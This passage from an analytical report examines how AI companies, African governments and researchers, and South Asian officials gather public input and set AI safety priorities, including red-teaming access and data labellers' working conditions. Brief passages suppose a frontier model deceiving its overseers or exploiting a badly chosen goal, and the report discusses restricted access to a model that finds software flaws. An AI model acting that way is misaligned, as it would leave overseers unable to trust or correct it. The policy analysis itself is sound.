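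OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams experimenting with democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and the ten winning teams had members from 12 countries. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less well in those languages. The grants led OpenAI to set up a team to collect public input, but did not directly produce a new model rule.

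Meta's community forums are more like citizens' assemblies. Participants read background material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer a survey. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the forums. Democracy Technologies describes the collaboration as the first deliberative poll that a private company started to collect opinions relevant to its products.

The 2024 forum was the only one in the table held entirely outside North America and Europe. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants preferred AI agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones, and supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control this. Both preferences suit a company that wants to sell personalised AI. Nobody asked participants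 whether personalised agents worried them more than risks such as election deepfakes or job losses, so the results don't show their risk priorities.

Meta says its 2023 forum helped persuade designers to give AI agents a neutral default manner and guided features that tell users when they are dealing with AI. It promised to publish more about how it uses the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forums as an addition to advice from experts and academics, so Meta may have taken outside advice even where the link between a forum and a decision is weak.

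Google DeepMind's published consultations covered fewer countries. For a 2024 study called STELA, its researchers held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how a chatbot should behave. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, were among the STELA researchers. Another DeepMind project that year worked with several thousand people in the UK to test whether AI could help groups find common ground, but it studied public debate and did not consult participants on the company's models.

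Since 2024, CIP has also run its own surveys, the Global Dialogues, in which it regularly polls around a thousand people across dozens of countries. It has more control over the questions in these surveys than in a company's project, but companies have no obligation to act on the answers. A thousand people spread across that many countries are also too few for reliable national results.

### How one preference became a rule

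OpenAI's 2025 exercise is the easiest to trace from a question put to the public to a rule for its models. The company wanted to compare public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that about a third of the participants lived in the US and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. All of them had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

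Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt OpenAI had selected and explained their rankings, but they didn't read the Model Spec. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time on average, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

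OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and checked whether they would bring the Spec closer to the public's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. Staff then decided which proposals to adopt, considering safety policy and changes they were already planning.

One adopted proposal concerned political persuasion. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) compares this with the new wording, which allows political content for a broad audience and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. Two months later the new wording appeared in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so this consultation meets the second criterion for inclusion,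 a changed text, although the change clarified what the rule already allowed.

OpenAI rejected a bigger change that many participants wanted, which was to allow more political content tailored to individuals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company was worried about individual political targeting on a large scale. The Spec still forbids such targeting, and one of its examples is a request to turn Indian voters against their government.

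I think OpenAI was right to overrule the public here, and its reason shows the limits of asking only about values. 

Participants judged answers one at a time, and a single persuasive letter to a neighbour may seem harmless even though sending a million of them would be dangerous. People who study elections in India or Kenya could have told OpenAI how such a campaign would work there, but the exercise wasn't designed to include them.

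OpenAI didn't check with participants that the new wording matched what they meant, and its account doesn't link the change to people from any one country. The data would rarely support such a link anyway. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 17 participants per prompt. If a third of them were in the US, about 11 were spread across the other 18 countries, so a typical country had one participant or none judging a given prompt.

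Summarising the answers can also remove minority views. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants' suggestions included explaining the Islamic context and assessing the effects on gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. The short list for this prompt included gender equality but not the Islamic context. They warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among participants.

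### Claude users' worries by region

Anthropic's interviews are the only company exercise covered here that produced detailed regional figures on people's worries about AI. Claude asked people first what they wanted from AI, then whether it could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. Separate Claude-based tools sorted the answers into categories, and an answer could fall into more than one.

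The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Misinformation (13.6%), surveillance and privacy (13.1%) and malicious use (13.0%) were less common. Existential risk, which included uncontrollable AI, came up in 6.7% of interviews, bias and discrimination in 5%, and environmental harm in 4%.

| Region | Interviews (approximate) | Worried about jobs and the economy | Not positive about AI overall |
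|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5% | 26.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9% | 34.5% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6% | 34.5% |

Anthropic labels the last column "negative", but it must include neutral views, because 67% of all interviewees were positive and the column averages 33%.

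Users in poorer regions named most kinds of worry less often. About 18% of those in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in South Asia had no worries, compared with 8% in North America. This explains part of the regional gap in worry about jobs. Among people with at least one worry, about 26% in South Asia and 27% in North America mentioned jobs or the economy, but the figure for Sub-Saharan Africa remained lower, at about 22%.

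Worries also differed between richer regions. Surveillance and privacy came up in 17% of interviews in Western Europe but only 7% in East Asia, where people more often feared losing the ability to think for themselves (18%). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian figure is weak evidence about the Chinese students who put surveillance first.

The results cover only people who had already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. In a country where few people use AI at work, that group may be unusually enthusiastic, as Anthropic suggests. Anthropic adds that job losses may seem abstract where AI has barely entered the workplace. The results are therefore weak evidence about the general public in Nigeria or Bangladesh, and even weaker evidence about researchers there.

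Anthropic said the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It planned a follow-up study of users' wellbeing and more research on concerns such as economic harm. It didn't name a rule, safety test or release decision that the interviews had changed.

### Asking specialists which harms to test for

OpenAI's June 2023 pilot with CIP did ask about harms, but it asked the American public. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the organisers wanted a ranked list of risks to inform model tests and release criteria. OpenAI doesn't appear to have identified a test or release that changed because of the pilot.

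Google came closer to consulting local specialists in its Amplify Initiative, which its research division described in 2025. Google and local researchers recruited 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, including doctors, bankers and human rights advocates. The experts used a phone app to write 8,091 prompts designed to expose model failures, in seven languages including Luganda, Swahili and Chichewa. The prompts covered misinformation and other sensitive subjects. They provided material for new tests, but Google had set the broad themes and didn't show that a failed test would delay a model's release.

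OpenAI has used foreign professionals' knowledge too. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, it worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote the criteria for judging whether an answer was safe and useful. Later that year, 261 Indian experts helped it write IndQA, a set of questions in 12 languages about Indian culture and everyday life. HealthBench can reveal dangerous advice, but IndQA mainly tests knowledge, so a model could do well on it and still discriminate by caste.

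In all these projects, the company chose the subject before it recruited the experts. The workers in Kenya and elsewhere whom companies pay to label data also apply the company's definition of harm and seldom get to change it.

### Who advises on safety and sees models early

Companies also recruit outside red-teamers before a release, and OpenAI's group became more international. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that its roughly 50 experts tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably affected which risks they noticed. For GPT-4o in 2024, it used more than 100 testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. This is better evidence of inclusion than a public survey, because the testers saw unfinished versions and OpenAI could still act on their findings, but it doesn't show who chose the priorities.

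The advisers companies name publicly are a narrower group. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a Californian testing group now called METR, with key ideas behind its first safety framework in 2023. OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, announced in October 2025, had eight members, none of whom worked for an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the British AI Security Institute and used outside assessors such as Apollo Research, which began in London. Japan is a partial exception, since Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to work with the country's safety institute on evaluation. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, but not to include anyone from a particular region.

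Access was especially narrow for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Japan's government. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and let selected organisations use it to repair their systems first. All 11 outside launch partners it named, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, were headquartered in the US. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software received access.

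Security is a strong reason to restrict a model like this, since each additional user increases the chance of a leak. Repairs to widely used software also protect people in Nairobi if they install the updates, but those repairs don't fix a flaw in a Kenyan payment system that none of the selected organisations maintains. Countries with few cybersecurity staff may need the most help finding such flaws, but they may also find it hardest to keep the model secure.

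Speed and cost matter for less dangerous models. In a 2024 paper on external red-teaming, Lama Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that it takes a lot of time and money, that testers may learn dangerous information, and that early access can give some groups an advantage. Including testers from more countries means finding, paying and supervising more people shortly before a launch, when a delay is expensive.

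Shayne Longpre and other independent researchers answered some of these arguments in March 2024. They objected that companies choose their own evaluators and can favour people they already know or expect to agree with them. They proposed letting independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets access, and protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Public opinion gives them some support, since only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's own poll trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The poll didn't cover other countries.

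Independent selection would make access fairer, but it wouldn't remove the security risk of a model that can break into computers. Companies could still ask outsiders what to test on such models. Google's African experts wrote their prompts on ordinary phones, and a company can run such prompts on an unreleased model without giving the people who wrote them access to it.

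## African researchers and governments on which risks come first, 2024 to 2026

Google chose the themes before it asked African experts to write test prompts. Since 2024, African governments and researchers have also published their own priorities. The governments mostly want economic growth and treat AI's harms as something to manage while pursuing it. Before 2023, researchers wrote mainly about missing languages and foreign companies. They now want more work on safety, but they disagree about which harms count as safety problems.

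### Growth first in Accra and Kigali

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra that July, proposes 15 actions. The first is regulation. The next four would spread AI in government, in sectors such as farming and health, in private companies and among start-ups. Ethical principles come tenth and technical standards for safety eleventh. The order therefore puts some protections before growth and others after it.

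One of the strategy's four groups of risks is environmental, and covers carbon emissions, water for cooling data centres, and electronic waste. Another, structural risks, includes job losses, gender inequality and intellectual property. A third, risks to African values, includes disinformation, foreign influence, the misuse of indigenous knowledge and unlawful surveillance of citizens. The strategy doesn't say who would carry out the surveillance, which made it easier for governments to adopt.

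The African Union's section on safety is mostly about cybersecurity. It defines a safe system as one that intruders can't enter and whose owners deal with breaches quickly. It sorts threats into digital, political and physical ones, citing a British government paper on generative AI. The section doesn't discuss AI that escapes human control, but it does cover at least one catastrophic risk, warning that a military system could wrongly predict an attack, leading one side to prepare for war and the other to respond in kind. The African Union also promised a group of experts on AI, peace and security, which it had appointed by 2025.

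The Kigali declaration of April 2025 names far fewer harms. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text, which 52 countries signed along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology. The declaration mentions privacy, cybersecurity, carbon emissions and general safeguards against harm, but not disinformation, bias, job loss or weapons. Most of the text concerns training, shared data, computing power, markets and a planned $60 billion investment fund.

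The summit that produced the declaration was about economic opportunities for African workers. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025) reports that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, opened it by saying that Africa "must not be just a market for AI". The declaration was meant to attract investors, so it is a poor guide to what its signatories fear. The organisers also knew about the safety debate. The Star (2025) reports that the Kenyan company Qhala helped coordinate the declaration, and four months later someone from Qhala co-wrote a paper that criticised how little it covered safety.

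### How much African governments say about safety

Iluobe and Selvan looked for the same balance in the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated all 14 documents high on development, but their ratings for safety varied widely:

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
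| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Half of the strategies scored at least medium to high on safety, yet according to the paper's abstract, African governments "devote comparatively little attention to AI safety". Both can be true if "comparatively" means compared with the attention they give to development. The safety rating also covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a strategy could score high by discussing data protection at length without mentioning advanced AI.

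Iluobe and Selvan mainly criticize governments for concentrating on harms such as disinformation, privacy violations and bias, and neglecting structural risks such as concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology and misaligned AI. They plausibly explain this by noting that disinformation has identifiable victims, including politicians who appear in deepfakes, and that existing regulators can deal with some of it, while no single ministry can do much about the concentration of power in a few foreign companies.

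Their table doesn't rate structural risks separately, so readers can't check how large this gap is. There is also some evidence against it. Iluobe and Selvan report that Kenya's strategy covers "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which sound like structural risks, and the African Union's list includes foreign influence and threats to democracy. Whether these count as "sustained engagement" is a matter of judgement.

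Iluobe and Selvan coded the documents by hand, which unavoidably involves judgement. They read every document in full, which helps with a small and varied collection, but they don't report having two people code the same document independently and compare results. Their 35 speeches and statements come from ten countries and the African Union, about three each on average, so one unusual speech could change a country's rating. They also excluded some material because of language and translation problems.

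Iluobe and Selvan class Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as "development champions", whose leaders say little about risk in public speeches. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Morocco was the only country whose statements they rated cautious, and the only one they rated below high on development. They say it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI.

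### An African safety agenda

Samuel Segun and 24 colleagues proposed a plan for the continent in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025. They define safety to include environmental and economic harm as well as existential risk, and sort African examples under the three headings of the International AI Safety Report.

The malicious uses they discuss include face-recognition cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe, election disinformation, fraud with cloned voices, and sexual deepfakes of women in politics and journalism. Malfunctions include medical tools that stop during power cuts and models that work badly outside the West. The systemic risks are mainly environmental damage and lost jobs. Kenya and Ghana have built up call centres and other outsourced services for foreign companies, and AI could take over much of this work before these services lead to better jobs.

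Using the report's headings makes African concerns easier to compare with those of frontier researchers, but comparing headings alone would overstate their agreement because the same words can mean different things. Segun and colleagues use "loss of control" in a heading, but the passage below it is about private military companies, terrorist propaganda and armed groups seizing military technology, not AI escaping human control.

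The evidence for some of the examples is also thin. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but the BBC article they cite is about misinformation over candidates' academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the example, citing Segun and colleagues. A better-documented example comes from OpenAI, which reported that it banned accounts that used ChatGPT to produce comments about Ghana's presidential election, though this doesn't show that the comments changed any votes.

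To show how little governments were doing, Segun and colleagues use an index that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Its researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its strategy. The plan has five parts:

- a policy approach that protects the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's harms
- an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models and study risks
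- public education about AI
- an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years

The warning system fits African conditions best, because companies do little monitoring in languages such as Oromo, and false rumours can lead to violence. It could also be the most dangerous part of the plan, because software that finds inflammatory messages in Oromo can also find criticism of the government, and Segun and colleagues warn that many African leaders don't tolerate opposition. They want journalists and peace workers to receive the warnings, but they don't say who would run the system or how to stop a government from misusing it. They also don't estimate the cost of any part of the plan.

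### Severe risk in a small economy

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) concentrate on disasters involving frontier AI. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both define a disaster as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold for deaths but replace the one for damage with 5% of a country's yearly output.

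A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the UK's yearly output, and the country could probably cover it by borrowing. The same loss would be more than 150% of Kenya's output, which is about $130 billion. Under the 5% rule, the threshold is $180 billion for the UK, $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. An AI-assisted attack that cost Kenya $10 billion but killed few people would therefore count as severe under this rule, though not under the companies' definitions. The threshold is still high enough to exclude the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which cost an estimated 2.4% of yearly output, even if AI had caused it.

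The definition also requires that the disaster wouldn't have happened without frontier AI and that it happens fairly suddenly. A system that contributed to 1,000 deaths over ten years would be a social problem but not a severe AI risk. Ireri and colleagues wanted to direct scarce money to the most extreme dangers, but their definition excludes many of the harms in Segun and colleagues' paper.

### Why a test may not carry over

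Ireri and colleagues explain disasters as a combination of hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness that lets the danger do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). Laboratory tests mostly measure the hazard, so the same model can do more damage in a country where vulnerability and exposure are greater, even though its test results are the same.

They illustrate this with malaria. From 1955, the World Health Organization ran a global campaign to eliminate the disease through sustained spraying. It succeeded in many regions but failed in tropical Africa, where malaria was widespread and health services were weak. The campaign had taken a method that worked in some places and used it elsewhere with little adaptation.

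Medical AI may have the same problem. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only about 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal care.

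Suppose the hazard is that a model in these clinics mistakes the early signs of a dangerous infection for malaria, because it was trained mostly on data from Western and Chinese patients. In a large hospital, a specialist might notice the mistake or order another test. In a clinic with one nurse and no working laboratory, probably nobody would, and a power cut could delay the report that would have warned other clinics. If hundreds of clinics use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week. Testing the model against American medical records might have missed the danger.

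This reasoning is sound, but Ireri and colleagues don't test a model in an African clinic or estimate how likely such a failure is. They also say little about what would happen without the model. A nurse working alone makes mistakes too, and AI may reduce them. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without one. OpenAI helped run that study, and the result may not hold in rural clinics, where conditions are worse. But it suggests that keeping a tool out until someone has tested it locally can also harm patients.

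Ireri and colleagues argue that misalignment works the same way everywhere, because developers in Lagos and London use the same kinds of models and training methods. A model that learned to exploit a badly chosen goal could do so in either city. African languages and conditions might expose faults that English-language tests miss, but they wouldn't create a different kind of misalignment. An African institute with little money could therefore leave most basic alignment research to others and focus on languages, infrastructure and weak institutions.

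The two research papers aren't independent evidence of what African researchers think. Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock worked on both, and British and Canadian aid money supported Segun and colleagues' paper and Shock's part of the other. Chinasa Okolo, who co-wrote Ireri and colleagues' paper, also commented on Iluobe and Selvan's. These researchers may well have reached their own conclusions, but nobody has surveyed African AI researchers to find out how many share them.

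### Harms that begin after a model leaves the laboratory

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research group, thinks the international AI safety agenda focuses on the wrong part of the problem. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use a system on people. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, digital identity schemes that people can't refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal.

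She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention but argues that the usual safety measures depend on other institutions. If a company publishes a report on its model's failures, journalists can read it, regulators can investigate and victims can sue. Where courts are slow and regulators have few staff, the same report may change nothing, and a model that passes every frontier safety test can still do harm.

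Orembo somewhat overstates how much the safety institutes ignore, since their joint tests have covered privacy, fraud and safeguards in Swahili. Her argument is stronger on welfare and credit, because testing a model can't show whether a rejected applicant has somewhere to complain.

That is also a problem for her solution, a regional safety institute under the African Union. Such an institute could find out whether a model mistranslates medical instructions into Luganda, but it couldn't give people a right of appeal, which would take legislation, an ombudsman or a working court. Kenya has set up a scheme for supervising new AI applications through its communications regulator, which is closer to what her welfare and credit examples require.

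Orembo calls deployment harms "existential" because they slowly destroy people's livelihoods. Ireri and colleagues would exclude many of these harms because they are slow. An African institute would have to choose between these views when it hired its first staff, because people who can model a sudden epidemic usually can't investigate a lender.

### The work behind a safe model

Kenyan data labellers and content moderators suffer harm that neither model tests nor Orembo's two categories cover. Labellers tag images and judge chatbots' answers to train models, while moderators review disturbing material on social media. The harm happens while companies build or maintain a system, and it doesn't show up in the finished model's answers.

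Labelling work that harms workers can even help a model pass its safety tests. A 2023 TIME investigation, cited by Computer Weekly, found that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour reviewing toxic content for OpenAI. Their labels helped teach software to recognise violent and sexual text. A tester who found that a chatbot refused to produce such text would record a success, even if reading thousands of examples had harmed the workers. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans still do underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

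Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 1,100 members, surveyed workers in 2026 with WageIndicator, which collects pay data. According to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings ($170) from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and men about 26,100 shillings ($200). Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned enough to cover WageIndicator's estimate of living and working costs, including internet and electricity. Six in ten workers found the job mentally exhausting.

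Only 57 people answered, all volunteers, and the survey took place just after more than 1,000 workers lost their jobs at Sama, a Nairobi company whose contract Meta had ended. The results may exaggerate how worried labellers usually are. The monthly averages also don't account for hours worked, so they can't show whether women earned less than men for the same work.

Former moderators have also taken these complaints to court. In one case, 185 of them alleged that Meta's contractors paid about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 for similar work elsewhere, according to Business Today. A Kenyan appeal court ruled in 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to an allAfrica summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

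The layoffs at Sama complicate the case for stricter rules. The workers objected to their pay and conditions, but losing their jobs also hurt them, and Kenya's government treats outsourcing as a source of growth. If Kenya alone required higher pay, companies could send the work to a cheaper country. A requirement that applied to the companies buying the labels, wherever the labelling takes place, would be harder to avoid, but Kenya can't impose one by itself.

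The continental strategy's list of main risks includes job losses but not the conditions of people who work on AI. Segun and colleagues' section on labour also leaves out these conditions. The workers have made them a priority, largely through their association and lawsuits, while most of the African safety papers have focused on what finished systems do.

### Whether safety is a luxury

Iluobe and Selvan consider whether AI safety is a luxury in the economic sense, meaning something people spend a larger share of their income on as they get richer. The argument for calling it a luxury is that a government that can't pay enough nurses should not spend money on uncertain dangers from AI systems built abroad. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu went further in 2025, saying that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people there lack basic electricity.

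Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening, so safety isn't only about the distant future. They add that technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize, so lobbying partly creates the apparent choice between growth and safety. This second reply is weaker than the first, because a health minister would have too little money even if companies didn't lobby.

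Another reply is that poor countries need protection more because they are less able to handle emergencies. Ireri and colleagues argue that weak state capacity makes harm more likely, because attackers face fewer obstacles, and leaves fewer ways to limit the damage. Low-income countries have only a handful of the teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents.

This reply works when a response team saves more than it costs. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs it $2 million a day. Recovery takes 30 days without a team and 10 days with one. The expected yearly loss is 0.1 × 30 × $2 million = $6 million without the team and 0.1 × 10 × $2 million = $2 million with it. If the team costs less than the $4 million it saves, the country can spend the difference on nurses. But if the chance of an attack is 1%, the team saves only $400,000 a year, and the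 nurses may be a better use of the money.

The reply therefore depends on how often attacks would happen, and the evidence on that is poor. Segun and colleagues cite a count of 840 million "cyber threats" in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but such counts usually include automated probes that do no damage. Poor countries also have fewer digital services to attack. The African Union suggests that Africa is less vulnerable to some misuse of AI because it has digitised little of its heritage. That protection is shrinking as governments move more services online and internet use grows. The African Union puts internet use on the continent at 40% in 2023, up from 20% in 2015.

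The luxury argument is persuasive against paying for basic alignment research in Lusaka or a frontier testing laboratory in every African capital, because other countries can do that work and share the results. It is much weaker against testing a system that a government is about to use in its own hospitals, because the cost of testing is part of the cost of installing the system.

That cost may be lower than it looks. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project using 50 million tokens of output from a leading model could cost $6,000 a month. But at their price of $10 per million tokens, the output would cost $500, so $6,000 looks like a yearly total. Hardware for running large open models costs from $40,000 to $300,000 or more. Even $300,000 is 0.6% of the $50 million that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI planned to spend on clinics. Salaries, translation and collecting local medical data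 would add to the cost.

African governments have at least named a fund that could pay for testing. The Kigali declaration says the $60 billion fund will help create a "safe, inclusive, and competitive" AI economy, but its list of investments covers infrastructure, companies, training and research, and sets nothing aside for testing. About 0.1% of the fund would match the British safety institute's first annual budget.

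## South Asian priorities and the Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 to 2026

India had more influence over the later AI summits than any other country in the Global South. It co-chaired the Paris summit with France in February 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, and hosted the next one in New Delhi a year later. By then Indian officials had published a long list of harms, from deepfakes to loss of control, but the New Delhi declaration names almost none of them.

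### What Indian officials listed

In July 2025 India's IT ministry appointed a committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, to draft a national approach to AI. The ministry released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. A government summary, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), gives the risks in this order:

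- malicious use, such as misinformation and cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
- lack of transparency about personal data
- market concentration and geopolitical instability
- loss of control over AI systems
- threats to national security and critical infrastructure

The committee also warned that recommendation systems can exploit children and that deepfakes disproportionately target women.

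The order probably isn't a ranking. Another official release (Press Information Bureau, 2025) introduced the same guidelines with bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of risk. The committee thought India needed a risk assessment based on evidence of actual harm, and recommended a national database of AI incidents. CeRAI, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, makes a similar case in its *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* and also asks for standard Indian definitions of AI risk and harm.

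One of the committee's seven principles is "innovation over restraint", so India's government still worried about getting too little AI, as it had in 2018. The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of the risks, and it mostly recommended voluntary measures. But to prevent loss of control, it wanted mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. Such oversight would help if software ran a power grid badly, but it would help less if a frontier model deceived its overseers, so the committee may have meant something milder by "loss of control" than the International AI Safety Report does.

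### What the safety institute works on

The projects a government pays for are better evidence of its priorities than a list of risks, because a government can always add another risk to a list. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes a central hub, with universities and companies carrying out the projects. The government had already chosen eight projects in an earlier round. *IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development* lists the themes of that round, which included bias, privacy, explainable AI, auditing, and ways to make a model forget data.

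In October 2025 the government chose five more from over 400 proposals, according to Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025):

- three tools for detecting deepfakes, one of them developed with a state forensic department
- a test for gender bias in language models that advise farmers
- a tool for testing the security of generative AI

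Judging by their themes and titles, none of the 13 projects is mainly about loss of control or biological weapons. The government set the themes before it invited proposals, so they reflect officials' priorities more than researchers'. The choice is reasonable for a new institute, because IndiaAI, the government body that runs it, wants approaches to safety that are "relevant to the developing world", and other countries' institutes already test frontier models. But India doesn't belong to their testing network, so it has no vote on what they test.

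The London survey of 2024 didn't report Indian AI researchers' worries separately, so it doesn't show whether they agree with their government.

### Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

The evidence from India's neighbours is even more limited, and much of it concerns women's safety and local languages. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation, which runs a helpline for victims of online harassment, has drawn attention to sexual deepfakes of women in public life. LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo, has built datasets for detecting false news in Bengali and Sinhala.

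In 2024 Dipto Das and colleagues at North American universities audited software that judges whether Bengali text is positive or negative. They found that its scores could change with the gender, religion or nationality expressed in a sentence. A company that used such software to moderate comments might unintentionally treat Hindus and Muslims, or Indians and Bangladeshis, differently.

These groups studied problems for which they had data and expertise. They weren't ranking risks, so we can't infer from their work what they think of cyberattacks or superintelligence. Pakistan's government has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2013, so the region's concerns extend beyond deepfakes and biased software.

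### What people from the regions asked for before Paris

Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, published recommendations shortly before the Paris summit. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, wrote on behalf of members in India, Bangladesh, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. They set five objectives:

- AI safety institutes in the Global South
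- a worldwide moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons
- responsible use of AI for the UN's development goals
- protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- less language and cultural bias in AI systems

The eight signatories wanted a feasibility study on the institutes within six months. They also suggested that summit organisers consult governments that hadn't attended, since some may not have been invited, some may have lacked the staff, and others may have had no interest in the agenda. The signatories were young campaigners, not a representative sample of any population, and most of their recommendations were for rich countries to carry out. Still, two of their five objectives concern institutions and weapons that commentators often describe as Northern preoccupations.

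Okolo edited the Brookings Institution's series on AI safety, which came out in February 2025. Her contributors covered Africa, Southeast Asia, Oceania, the Caribbean and Latin America, but not South Asia. At a webinar on 19 February, recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), they disagreed considerably about what safety meant:

- Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, said the AI safety movement had failed. He wanted it to deal with present damage, such as data centres' use of water and power in the Pacific.
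- Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies emphasised dependence on foreign systems, control of local data, and jobs in tourism and call centres.
- Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, said the region had no clear definition of AI safety, and that Spanish had no perfect translation for the term.
- Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group, defined safety as preventing societal harm from frontier AI, including current risks that could grow.
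- Jam Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the piece on Southeast Asia, concentrated on frontier AI's help to hackers and to the region's scam centres, which employ hundreds of thousands of people.

Okolo recruited these contributors to question Western ideas of safety, but at least two of them still focus on frontier AI. Kraprayoon's example doesn't fit the usual division between present and future harms, because the scam centres already exist and he expected better models to make them worse.

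### The two texts compared

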